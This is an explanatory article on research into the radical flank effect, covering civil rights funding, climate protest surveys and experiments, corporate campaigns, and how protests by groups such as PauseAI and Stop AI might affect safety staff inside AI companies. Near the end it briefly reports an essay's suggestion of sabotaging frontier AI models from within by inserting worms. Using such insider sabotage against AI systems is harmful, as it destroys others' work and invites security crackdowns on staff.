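# Radical flank effect research and the dispute over activist pressure on AI labs

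## What the radical flank effect is and why it matters to AI protest

The radical flank effect is the change, for better or worse, that the more extreme part of a social movement causes in the standing of its milder part. Sociologists have studied it since the 1980s, first in the American civil rights movement and more recently in climate protest. Activists now march to the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies, and a few have blocked the doors. Some employees of these companies also want more caution and work for it from within. People now invoke the radical flank effect in a dispute over whether the protests give these employees more influence or less. Much of the research they cite is about public opinion, and it may or may not apply inside a company.

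### Contrast and assimilation

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect." His encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects* describes a process involving radicals, moderates, and outsiders who react to both. The radicals' actions change the moderates' reputation or effectiveness. The effect is positive if support for the moderates rises and negative if it falls. Haines adds that whether a group counts as radical or moderate depends on how legitimate the relevant outside audience considers its aims, rhetoric and tactics. This matters a good deal for AI companies, because a petition that seems mild to a newspaper reader may seem like insubordination to a chief executive.

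Suppose the heating fails in a block of flats. One tenant writes to the landlord every week, while another stops paying rent and paints slogans across the lobby. The landlord may find the letter-writer more reasonable by comparison and be willing to negotiate with them, which is a contrast effect. Or he may lump the two together as troublemakers and stop opening the letters, which is an assimilation effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, borrow both terms from psychology and match contrast to the positive radical flank effect and assimilation to the negative one. They also point out that moderates can encourage contrast by publicly disowning the radicals, while the movement's opponents can encourage assimilation by insisting that the two are the same.

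Radicals can also help moderates without improving anyone's reputation, as when a landlord mends the boiler only to end a rent strike. In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, Chenoweth and Schock (2015) include this route in their review of the literature, describing how radicals create a crisis that the authorities settle in the moderates' favour. An opinion survey would not detect this effect. The review also lists harms beyond reputation, including repression of all challengers and a drop in the number of people willing to take part.

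### Radical tactics and radical agendas

Part of the disagreement in this field comes from the word "radical". Chenoweth and Schock found scholars applying it to a group's methods, to the amount of change it seeks, and to its rhetoric and unwillingness to compromise. For AI protest, the distinction between methods and demands matters most. Radical tactics are extreme methods, such as blockades or property damage, while a radical agenda is an extreme demand, such as an immediate ban. A group can have one without the other, for example by lobbying politely for a ban or by blocking a motorway to demand a modest home-insulation scheme.

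Simpson and colleagues varied tactics and agenda separately in their experiments because earlier researchers had seldom been able to separate the two. A partial exception is Olzak and Ryo's *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, which found that among black civil rights organisations, a wider variety of goals went with more protest, while a wider variety of tactics made a desired policy outcome more likely. The study measured variety rather than extremity, so it doesn't directly test the effect of a radical flank. But it does suggest that goals and tactics have different consequences, and that a finding about blockades may have little bearing on a group whose only radical feature is its demands.

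### Haines and the money of the civil rights movement

The idea is older than Haines's term for it. In 1975 the political scientist Jo Freeman wrote about a radical flank in the American women's movement, and argued that lesbian and socialist feminists had strengthened the bargaining position of mainstream groups such as the National Organization for Women. Haines published the first systematic study in 1984 and returned to the subject in a 1988 book. He challenged the popular belief that black militancy had hurt moderates by producing a "white backlash".

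He tested the belief with money. If militancy damaged the moderates, then the support they drew from outside the movement should have shrunk. Haines therefore gathered figures on the outside income of seven civil rights organisations: gifts and grants from individuals, churches, labour unions, foundations, corporations, miscellaneous organisations and government. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of the book, gives his ranking from most moderate to most radical:

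1. National Urban League
2. National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP)
3. Legal Defense and Educational Fund
4. Southern Regional Council
5. Southern Christian Leadership Conference
6. Congress of Racial Equality (CORE)
7. Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC)

Leaders at the time saw a similar spread. In Time's *The Big Five in Civil Rights*, CORE's director James Farmer likened the NAACP to the Justice Department, the Urban League to the State Department and his own group to "the nonviolent Marines". Later summaries are less precise. Social Change Lab, a research group that has tested the effect in Britain, cites Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference as Haines's example of a radical organisation. Haines ranked it fifth of seven, more radical than the NAACP but less so than CORE or SNCC.

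The figures cover 1952 to 1970. Outside income for the moderate groups generally rose from 1957, income for the movement as a whole climbed steeply in the 1960s, and outside income for CORE and SNCC generally fell after 1965. James Ozden, the founder of Social Change Lab, summarises the study in Waging Nonviolence's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it*. He says funding grew to roughly five to seven times its initial level around the peak of radical action in the early 1960s, with most of the money coming from elite white groups and more of it going to the moderates than to the radicals. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased the moderates' funding. He also looked, more briefly, at legislation. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and these laws met old demands of the NAACP and the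 Urban League. Haines interpreted this as officials choosing the moderate option once there was a radical one.

Morgan reports that 46 percent of Haines's income figures are either estimates or missing. This is less damaging than it sounds, because most of the gaps are in the figures for the Southern Christian Leadership Conference and CORE, which would not release complete records, while Haines wanted to explain the moderates' income. Her other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Haines credits the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers with making the moderates more acceptable, yet includes neither group in his income data.

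The bigger problem is showing that radicals caused the change in donations. Total donations could have risen simply because civil rights had become a popular cause. The split after 1965 is stronger evidence, but it too has other possible explanations. Simpson and colleagues note that a faction may turn to radical tactics as a last resort because a moderate rival is already winning the public's attention. The radicals would then appear in the records to have caused a success that came before their radical tactics. Donors may also have had their own reasons for favouring moderates. The Rockefeller Archive Center describes the Ford Foundation's grants in the late 1960s as favouring established organisations that worked in education and the law. A funder with that preference would have supported the more moderate groups on Haines's list whatever the militants did.

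Chenoweth and Schock also object that Haines counted funding and support, which are means to a movement's goals, and said less about whether it achieved them. They cite work by Omar Wasow on the same period that found the opposite effect. Proximity to violent protest led more voters to choose Republican candidates, while nonviolent protest led voters to support Democrats. They also cite William Gamson's study of 53 American challenges between 1800 and 1945, where the presence of a more militant organisation did not make a less militant one with the same interests more likely to succeed. Their own analysis covers 106 nonviolent campaigns around the world that sought to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. Armed groups operating at the same time brought those campaigns no overall benefit and were associated with lower participation. This result shouldn't be applied to a sit-in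 at an office, which is very different from armed rebellion. But it does show how much conclusions about radical flanks can depend on which outcome a researcher measures.

### Social Change Lab

Much of the recent evidence that people quote about protest comes from Social Change Lab. According to *James Ozden*, Ian Sinclair's interview for the Morning Star newspaper, Ozden founded the nonprofit in 2021 to inform "advocates, decision-makers and philanthropists", and was its director at the time of the interview. Social Change Lab calls itself aligned with effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good per unit of money or effort and supplies much of the funding for AI safety work. Its methods include literature reviews, polling and interviews with experts and policymakers.

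Social Change Lab works close to the activists it studies. It commissioned polling on a campaign by the climate group Just Stop Oil in April 2022, and it could survey people before the group's November motorway blockade because it knew the dates in advance. Ozden's article for Waging Nonviolence is openly sympathetic to radical climate protesters. But the organisation registered its plan for the November survey beforehand and published the data and code, so sceptics can check the work.

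### The groups protesting over AI

Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, published in November 2025, distinguishes between organisations that outsiders easily confuse. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, an international network, in 2023. It calls for a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems and mostly holds small demonstrations outside company offices. PauseAI US, led by the former animal welfare activist Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation within that network. It makes the same demand and stresses its commitment to nonviolence and obeying the law.

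Stop AI is the most radical of the groups. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024 out of "No AGI", a social media hashtag that completely rejected artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across most intellectual work). Its members practise civil disobedience, and police arrested three of them in February 2025 after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. According to PauseAI, the founders broke away because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. So the split was over tactics at least as much as over the agenda.

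ControlAI, which began in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI startup Conjecture, works through advertising and lobbying and holds no demonstrations. Its best-known success was getting British MPs and Lords to sign a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, started Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025. The group is trying to build a mass movement through marches. Despite its radical name, it makes the fairly moderate demand that legally binding citizens' assemblies decide how AI should develop.

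These groups already behave as the theory predicts. When OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices in November 2025 over threats from a man linked to Stop AI, PauseAI US said it had never worked with that group. Chenoweth and Schock describe the same tactic in the Texas women's movement, where moderates publicly distanced themselves from radicals and so gained a hearing from political elites. PauseAI's supporters also objected to the label "anti-AI" in the discussion of Transformer's guide, and Transformer amended the article to say that not all the groups oppose all AI. Both episodes look like attempts to avoid assimilation.

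The public probably can't tell the groups apart. Social Change Lab itself suggests that a positive effect may work best in large movements, where radicals and moderates are easy to distinguish. Britain's largest AI protest at the time, a London march that Pull the Plug and PauseAI organised in early 2026, drew about 300 people at its peak.

### Three outcomes that people merge

People in the AI dispute tend to conflate several things that a protest might change, including public support for moderate groups and support for policy, such as a law that would pause the training of large models. Contrast and assimilation most directly describe changes in support for moderate groups, which a survey can measure by asking people how far they identify with a named organisation. Support for policy need not change in the same way. In Social Change Lab's November 2022 survey, greater awareness of the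 radicals was associated with warmer feelings towards a moderate group but not with more support for climate policy.

The remaining outcome is influence inside a company. Simpson and colleagues focus on public support because, on the account they adopt, protesters win over the public, which then moves politics. They acknowledge that movements can also press institutions directly, but they set that route aside. Safety-minded staff rely heavily on direct pressure, since they need to persuade a handful of executives and some colleagues. Most of the public has never heard of these staff, and they have no membership drive or donation page through which public goodwill could help them. Haines's donors resemble the executives more than survey respondents do in one respect, because they too were a small, powerful group deciding whom to deal with. But a donor who disliked SNCC could give to the NAACP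 instead, while an executive annoyed by a blockade can refuse to listen to anyone.

A protest can even advance one of these outcomes while setting back another. It might help pass a law that binds every AI company but make managers at one of them suspicious of any employee who sounds like the protesters. Or it might leave public opinion unchanged but give a safety team the argument that delaying a release would spare the company trouble. To tell which of these happens, a researcher would need evidence from inside the company about whether managers grant more of the safety team's requests after a protest than before it, and whether they still invite its members to the meetings where they set release dates.

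## What surveys and experiments show about public support

Researchers have mostly studied how protest affects public opinion, which is easier to observe than what happens inside a company. Social Change Lab reviewed this research in 2022. Ozden and Glover concluded in *Protest movements* that most movements achieve little, but that protests can sway about 2 to 5 percent of the population on an issue. Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* rated the evidence on public opinion as moderate and the evidence on policy as more mixed. *Do Protests Work?*, a later critical review, found that the lab's main claims were well supported but that some of its evidence was weaker than the lab had reported.

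### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Social Change Lab's survey of November 2022 is more specific, because it covered both a radical group, Just Stop Oil, and a moderate one, Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity. From 7 to 11 November, Just Stop Oil supporters disrupted traffic by climbing onto gantries over the M25, the motorway that circles London. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people on the Friday before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards.

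*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, *Nature Sustainability*, 2024) reports that about 87 percent of respondents had already heard of Just Stop Oil before the blockade. The blockade could therefore mostly only make people more aware of a group they already knew. Average awareness rose from 2.71 to 2.92 on the survey's scale. The people whose awareness rose most also warmed most to Friends of the Earth. Each extra point of awareness went with a gain of 0.14 points in identification with the charity and 0.09 points in support for it.

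These coefficients appear to be in the raw units of the survey's scales. If so, the average rise in awareness (0.21 points) implies very small gains of about 0.03 points in identification and 0.02 points in support. Average identification rose by 0.08 points and average support by 0.06, so even if the link is entirely causal, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil explains only about a third of the improvement. Social Change Lab also reported that the share of people supporting Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, which it converted into 1.75 million Britons. But this is the total change over the fortnight, and the lab accepts that other news could have caused it.

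The other news was COP27, the United Nations climate conference, which ran from 6 to 18 November. Someone who followed climate stories closely then would have heard more about Just Stop Oil and might also have warmed to environmental charities. The lab replies that such a person should also have become more supportive of climate policy. Support for climate policies did rise overall, from 4.28 to 4.49, but it rose no more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown. The association was slightly negative and could easily have been chance (p = 0.19). This reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because coverage of the conference may have featured Friends of the Earth without changing anyone's mind about policy. The lab also concedes that asking about the two groups back to back may have increased the difference between them.

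There were some signs of polarisation. Among people who identified strongly with Friends of the Earth, those who knew more about Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies more, while among people who identified with it only weakly, those who knew more tended to support them less. This pattern was clear when the lab compared different people (p < 0.001) but much weaker when it tracked changes in the same people over the blockade (p = 0.14), and only the second comparison is evidence of the blockade's effect. Politically engaged people probably know more about protest groups and hold firmer views for or against climate policies, which would produce the first result even if no protest changed anyone's mind.

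### Experiments with invented groups

An experiment avoids the problem of competing news because the researcher randomly assigns who reads about the radicals. Simpson and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,772 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read about and rated one activist group, then did the same for a second, moderate group. The first group's tactics and agenda varied between participants, but everyone read the same description of the moderate group.

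In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one. It either held marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Participants rated the moderate group on 100-point scales:

| Rating of the moderate group | After reading about radical tactics | After reading about moderate tactics | Difference in standard deviations |
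|---|---|---|---|
| How radical its tactics seem | 14.94 | 19.14 | −0.21 |
| Identification with it | 59.02 | 53.78 | 0.17 |
| Support for it | 73.15 | 69.31 | 0.14 |
| Willingness to act for it | 53.13 | 48.88 | 0.13 |

The last column gives each difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. A gain of 0.14 is small. If two participants were picked at random, one from each condition, the one who had read about the stone-throwers would rate the moderates higher about 54 times in 100. In the other experiment, which used animal rights groups, the radicals doused meat lorries with blood and entrails. The gain was the same size, with average support for the moderates of 5.25 against 5.01 on a seven-point scale.

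The radicals lost far more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times the moderates' gain. A radical agenda cut support even more, from 4.46 to 2.53, but did almost nothing for the moderates. It slightly raised identification with them in the animal rights experiment and had no significant effect on any rating of them in the climate experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public treats actions as more reliable information than mission statements, which groups write with their image in mind.

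The procedure encourages participants to contrast the two groups, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone who has just rated a group of stone-throwers can easily compare it with a group that lobbies and circulates petitions. Outside an experiment, someone might see a blockade on the news in March and get a leaflet from a moderate group in June. By then they may remember only that climate activists are a nuisance and throw the leaflet away.

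Every participant read about two groups, so the experiments show that moderates do better next to radicals than next to other moderates, but they can't show how the moderates would have done alone. The stone-throwing radicals may have made the moderates look good, or a second peaceful group may have made them look unnecessary.

The participants were also bystanders rather than targets of the protest. This may be the most important limitation for the dispute over AI companies, because the executives whom safety-minded staff need to persuade are themselves targets of activist pressure.

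### Experiments with less welcome results

The largest test found evidence against the positive radical flank effect. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a preregistered experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Participants either read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These losses were larger for more extreme actions. The researchers found no evidence that a more moderate climate group gained support.

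This is hard to attribute to chance. If the researchers divided their sample evenly, each version had about 1,600 readers, and comparing two groups of that size would detect a gain of 0.14 standard deviations more than 95% of the time. The fall in policy support also has precedents. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* describes three earlier experiments, on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, in which extreme tactics lowered support for the cause because people identified less with the movement.

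But other researchers have found that disruptive protest did not reduce support for the cause. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, gave about 1,700 people in Germany a news report of a climate protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version the protesters stood in a park, in another they blocked the street, and in a third they blocked the street and a driver tried to drag one of them away. Support for the protesters' actions averaged 8.0 out of 11 for the park, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with the driver. Support for their demands did not differ significantly between versions, and neither did feelings towards Fridays for Future, the moderate school-strike movement, so there was no sign of contrast or assimilation.

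This may partly reflect how well Germans already knew such protests. The road blockades of the group Last Generation had been in the news for months, and 23 percent of the people who read about the park later recalled that the activists had blocked a street. A paragraph about a blockade was therefore unlikely to be participants' first exposure to a radical flank. The sample was also two-thirds male and leaned left, although the results were similar among women and among right-wing voters.

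In the second experiment of a study described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), extreme protests increased people's concern about climate change and their intention to act, compared with moderate ones. Nylund, one of the researchers, says that support fell for the activists who used the disruptive tactics but not for climate action. Joly and colleagues also found that radical activists were unpopular, but the French result on support for the cause was the opposite.

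### A gain that did not replicate

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) found the largest gain for moderates, but the finding has not held up well. In its first experiment, 485 British participants read about two groups protesting over a university's catering. In the conditions relevant here, one group was always peaceful, while the other either was also peaceful or harassed people and injured a security guard. Support for the peaceful group was half a standard deviation higher when the other group was violent, more than three times the gain that Simpson and colleagues found.

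The second experiment involved 455 Americans and a campaign against fracking. Moderates gained only 0.16 standard deviations of support, which was not statistically significant, while radicals lost about half a standard deviation compared with an identical group paired with another violent group. The contrast may therefore hurt radicals more than it helps moderates.

The first experiment is also hard to explain by a contrast effect, because participants rated the peaceful group as slightly *more* extreme when the other group was violent, yet identified with it more. In the second experiment, the radicals did not significantly change how extreme the moderates seemed. If support really did rise in the first experiment, something other than a milder image must have caused it.

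Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, reran the first experiment with 127 Americans and found a gain of 0.03 standard deviations. The sample was small and came from a different country than the original. The margin of error runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.4, so a gain of 0.50 looks doubtful, but a gain of 0.14 is well within the range.

### Why the results disagree

Chance probably explains some of the disagreement. If the true effect is about 0.14 standard deviations, an experiment with 160 people in each condition will reach statistical significance only about one time in four, and when it does, it will usually have overestimated the effect. Dasch and colleagues' two experiments found a large gain and an uncertain gain of 0.16, which is roughly what one would expect from studies of that size. The second result doesn't contradict Simpson and colleagues, whose figure is almost the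 same. Chance is a poor explanation for the French result, though, because that sample was so large.

Moderates' gains may also depend on whether they distance themselves from the radicals. In a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, *They're going too far* found that a radical flank raised support for a moderate group only when the moderates actively distanced themselves from the radicals' actions. Moderates who endorsed those actions gained no support. This fits the explanation that people must see the groups as separate before they can contrast them. But explicit distancing can't always be necessary, because the moderates in Simpson and colleagues' study gained support without mentioning the radicals. Perhaps participants in that study saw the groups as separate because they read a description of each in turn.

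The effect may also depend on the audience, though the evidence for this is thin. In Dasch and colleagues' second experiment, people sympathetic to environmentalism supported the moderates more when there was a radical flank, while unsympathetic people did not. This resembles the polarisation in the Just Stop Oil survey, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.107). Simpson and colleagues found no difference between Republicans and Democrats in either experiment.

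No one appears to have published a meta-analysis that pools the size of radical flank effects across studies. The closest is a systematic review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*. They found that radical groups usually strengthen or weaken moderates rather than leaving them unaffected, though this calls for some caution because studies that find no effect are harder to publish. They also judged a negative effect more likely when radicals use violence. The experiments don't fit this well, because Simpson and colleagues' stone-throwers and the group that injured a guard both seemed to help the peaceful groups alongside them.

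Press coverage could explain the difference. Participants in an experiment read a calm paragraph about each group, whereas newspaper readers see whatever their newspaper prints. The same article describes research by Meyer and colleagues on German coverage of climate protest. Reports on Last Generation focused on extremism and crime across all media. Quality newspapers still covered the demands of Fridays for Future, but right-wing populist outlets tended to treat all climate protesters as criminals. Readers of the populist outlets therefore see little of the contrast between the two groups that quality newspapers show.

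Simpson and colleagues' data show some sign of assimilation. Participants who read about radical tactics came to believe that other people supported the moderates more. When the researchers controlled for this belief, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support for the moderates was negative. Both processes may therefore operate at once, with the conditions of the experiment determining which is stronger. Moderates do seem to gain a little support when people see the groups side by side and can tell them apart. The evidence that this also happens with ordinary news coverage is limited, and comes mainly from the Just Stop Oil survey.

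### Experiments on AI messages

Social Change Lab has since turned to AI. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, starts from the observation that most people say they are worried about AI but very few act on it. The lab planned to have people read about different harms and then measure whether they would sign a petition or join a campaign.

In March 2026 the lab reported a preregistered experiment with 3,467 British adults. Environmental harms made people most willing to act, scoring 100 on the experiment's index. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38, and human extinction was lowest at 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so the experiment measured some behaviour as well as intentions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested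 messages on 1,063 people, also found existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group, but its strongest themes were jobs and children.

Both experiments varied the harm that people read about. Neither tested a radical flank effect, which would require varying what another group in the movement does. An organiser could use the results to choose the wording of a leaflet, but not to predict whether another group's blockade would make people more or less receptive to it.

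No published study appears to have tested a flank effect with AI groups, though one would not be difficult to run. Researchers could have some people read about a blockade by Stop AI, others about a peaceful march and others nothing about protest, then ask everyone about PauseAI a few weeks later. Reading about two groups back to back encourages people to contrast them, and the delay would remove that influence. The people who read nothing about protest would provide the missing baseline. The result could well differ from the one for climate protest, because many people may first hear of AI protest through a blockade and have no moderate group in mind to compare it with.

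## What past campaigns against companies suggest about AI labs

A company that activists target may concede just to stop the pressure, unlike the bystanders in these surveys and experiments. Corporate campaigns have won promises about eggs and genetically modified food this way. We can learn a fair amount from these campaigns about when companies concede, but much less about employees who privately agree with the activists.

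### How a protest could reach safety-minded staff

Suppose a safety researcher at an AI company wants outside experts to test each new model before its release, but her managers keep putting it off because the tests would take three weeks. Then protesters gather at the door with the same demand. Journalists call the press office, an MP writes to the chief executive, and a few job candidates raise the issue in interviews. Delay now causes problems for the company, but the managers don't want to negotiate with people who would like to shut it down. They look for someone reasonable who can tell them what would settle the matter, and the researcher already has a plan. She gets a budget for outside testers, and perhaps the authority to hold back a release until they have finished.

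This could go wrong at any point. The press office may satisfy the journalists with a statement while testing stays the same. Managers may prefer an outside charity as their reasonable partner, because its name looks better in a press release than an employee's. Or they may cut the budget once the news coverage ends.

The protest could also hurt her. Managers who hear her request that week may wonder whether she has been talking to the protesters. An executive who never wanted the testing can dismiss it as the protesters' idea. Walton College's *The Business and Politics of Radical Protest* describes politicians and regulators similarly using radicals as a straw man against moderates. A company that fears leaks may stop inviting her to meetings about release dates, even if it pays for the testing she proposed. Colleagues who notice may then keep quiet about their own doubts about a model.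 Researchers would struggle to detect this last effect because there is no record of objections that were never raised.

### Bargaining with companies

Scholars call it "private politics" when activists bargain directly with a company instead of asking a government to regulate it. In *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, Baron, Neale and Rao (2016) examined how a radical flank affects this bargaining. They built a mathematical model in which a confrontational activist and a cooperative one face two firms, one that cares only about profit and one that already regulates itself. They then ran an online experiment to estimate, among other things, how far activists favour one firm over the other.

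In the study, firms offered more cooperation to the cooperative activist when the confrontational one could do more harm. This is a positive radical flank effect that doesn't depend on public opinion. The cooperative activist benefits from the confrontational one's threat, which economists call a positive externality. Donors took advantage of this by moving money from the cooperative activist to the confrontational one, whereas Haines found that donors gave more to the moderates.

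The confrontational activist threatened the self-regulating firm with a milder campaign than it did the profit-maximising firm, and the self-regulating firm offered less. If the same is true of AI, a company with a reputation for caution would face milder protests and give its safety team less in response.

A firm in the study could avoid becoming the confrontational activist's target by working with the cooperative activist, but safety-minded staff usually can't offer a company that protection. Doubling the safety team's budget won't end the protests unless the protesters have said it would. The company also already employs the safety team, so it has less need to win them over with an offer. The study therefore gives more support to the claim that threats help outside moderates than to the claim that they help staff.

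### Cage-free eggs

Harris (2023) argues in *Corporate campaigns work* that AI safety should learn from animal advocates, who have run some of the most successful corporate campaigns of recent years. Between 2015 and 2018, advocates persuaded almost all the largest American and European retailers, fast food chains and catering companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. They later won worldwide pledges from 150 multinationals.

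The groups divided the work. "Good cop" organisations such as Compassion in World Farming built professional relationships with food companies and helped them improve, while "bad cop" organisations such as The Humane League were willing to use petitions, protests and bad publicity against companies that refused. Companies therefore had both a reason to change and a cooperative group to discuss the changes with.

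Harris takes his figures from Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of this work. By 2023 advocates had won about 3,000 corporate animal welfare policies in ten years. Almost 1,000 companies had kept their promise to go cage-free, which was 88 percent of the roughly 1,100 with a deadline before the end of 2022. That rate excludes companies with later deadlines, which may do worse.

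These figures also can't show how much the bad cops contributed. Harris recalls that The Humane League's British branch won about 50 commitments in its first year with one employee, mostly by asking. The companies may have agreed because they knew they would face a campaign if they refused, or because nobody had asked them before.

In Harris's view, AI safety in 2023 had credible experts at one end, such as those at the research centre GovAI, and small protest groups at the other. It lacked organisations in between whose permanent staff would put steady pressure on particular companies, starting with friendly meetings and turning to confrontation only if those failed.

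### Genetically modified crops

European campaigners won a bigger victory in the 1990s. Charlie Harrison's study of their protests, *Go Mobilize*, draws on 70 to 80 hours of research and a survey of six historians. He spent only about ten more hours on the lessons for AI, and he discloses that he has taken part in AI protests.

Public opposition to genetically modified (GM) food rose between 1996 and 1999, from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. The mad cow disease scandal and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had alarmed people about food and biotechnology, although neither involved GM crops. Several countries banned crops that the European Union had approved. Friends of the Earth pressed supermarkets to remove GM ingredients, and after the British chain Iceland did so in March 1998, other large chains followed within about a year. In June 1999 five governments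 refused to approve any new GM crops, beginning a de facto moratorium that Harrison dates from 1999 to 2002. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on less than 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

Some of the campaigners leafleted shoppers, while others blocked ships or destroyed crops. Those who destroyed crops kept their ties with mainstream environmental groups, apparently without ruining those groups' reputations. So moderates don't always have to disown radicals, though they did have to in the Austrian experiment.

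Destroying crops also made research more expensive. One British wheat trial needed an extra £180,000 of security. The number of European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, but companies also had little reason to test crops that governments had stopped approving, so the activists weren't responsible for the whole fall.

Harrison avoids overstating what the supermarket campaign achieved, because national bans had begun the year before. The campaigners also had Green allies in several governments, while he found no party in power that wanted to pause AI.

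### Whether AI companies would give in

Tyler Johnston, who had recently left The Humane League to explore similar campaigns on AI, replied to Harris that a company gives in when resisting the campaign would cost at least as much as meeting the demand. Suppose a restaurant chain spends £10 million a year on eggs, and cage-free eggs cost 15 percent more. Switching would cost an extra £1.5 million a year, so a campaign that threatens £2 million in lost sales and wasted management time should succeed.

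Nobody can do this calculation for a pause in AI development. Johnston points out that Google treated the launch of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an emergency, even though Google had over 90 percent of the search market. If a company believes that falling slightly behind could lose it the whole market, no plausible protest will outweigh that risk. Smaller demands are different. Publishing the results of tests a company has already run, for example, costs very little.

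Competition also makes it more damaging for a company to resist a campaign. If a three-week delay loses a company a fortune, so do three weeks in which its senior managers are dealing with a scandal. Harris suggested in reply that campaigners could turn the race to their advantage. This seems right for demands that can be met quickly. But a company that agrees to a long delay on its own gives the lead to a rival, so campaigners who want one would need to get several companies to agree at once or get a law passed.

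Customers had a lot of influence over supermarkets because they could easily shop elsewhere. Harrison doubts that AI companies are as exposed, because they weren't building their models for short-term profit (OpenAI lost about $540 million in 2022), many people use the models for free, and AI has so many uses that a boycott would be hard to organise. But the companies now have more customers to lose. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) reports that the Gemini app had 650 million monthly users and that over 70 percent of Google's cloud customers used its AI. Those business customers might be the better target, since the anti-GM campaigners got results from the supermarkets that sold the food. A bank or hospital could similarly refuse to buy a model without a published safety report.

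Campaigners also need to be able to check whether a company has kept its word. Johnston says food companies readily promise to care about animals but resist naming a standard that others could hold them to. When advocates wanted slower-growing chickens but didn't know which breeds were best, they asked companies to commit to whatever breeds a named certifier later approved. In 2023, Johnston could find no equivalent certifier for AI. Outsiders can easily see whether a company published a safety report on the day of a release, but they can't easily tell whether the tests were any good, or whether a company that promised to stop training a model has stopped.

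So Harris's analogy is much better for modest, checkable demands than for the pause that many AI protesters ultimately want.

### Climate activism

In a June 2025 essay for Waging Nonviolence, *Where is the AI safety movement?*, Social Change Lab compares AI safety with climate activism instead. It argues that movements need shared grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunities. Climate activists spent decades building these before Greta Thunberg's school strike spread around the world in 2018 and Extinction Rebellion disrupted central London in 2019. AI had no comparable movement, partly because people enjoyed using chatbots and found the risks abstract.

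This is advice on building a mass movement, but a campaign may not need one to win a concession from a company. Harrison found no anti-GM demonstrations of tens of thousands of people in the late 1990s. Some of the lab's history is also questionable. It says activists forced San Francisco to ban facial recognition by rallying around the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Detroit man whom the technology had misidentified. But the city passed its ban in May 2019, and police didn't arrest Williams until January 2020.

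The campaign for fossil fuel divestment is a closer parallel to PauseAI. The American writer Bill McKibben urged universities and other investors to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies, which he portrayed as a public enemy. His agenda was radical, but selling shares is a polite tactic. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman used text analysis software to study 42,000 news articles about climate change from 2011 to 2015. In *How Bill McKibben’s radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate*, published in The Conversation, they report that divestment spread rapidly as a topic and changed the terms of a polarised debate, while its financial effect was smaller.

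Hoffman says in the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate* that the campaign brought previously marginal ideas into the mainstream. One was "stranded assets", meaning oil and coal reserves that lose their value because nobody will be able to burn them. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a radical agenda did almost nothing for moderates. Such an agenda may work by giving journalists something new to write about, which a short experiment can't capture. But news articles are better evidence of what people discussed and when than of why. Oil prices collapsed in 2014, which could also have made journalists more interested in the industry's financial risks. The study also doesn't measure whether anyone inside an oil company gained influence.

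### Allies inside the company

Harrison supports considering disruption of high-profile AI events, but he warns that it could alienate safety researchers at AI companies. He thinks AI is unusual in this respect, since the anti-GM protesters had no allies inside Monsanto, their largest target. He is unsure whether this justifies a gentler strategy and calls for more research.

He worries that staff will turn against the protesters, but managers might also turn against the staff. While arguing against sabotaging chip factories, his essay suggests that direct action might work better from within the AI community, for example by "inserting worms to destroy frontier AI models". A security manager who read that would have a reason to watch the safety team more closely, even if nobody on the team had spoken to an activist.

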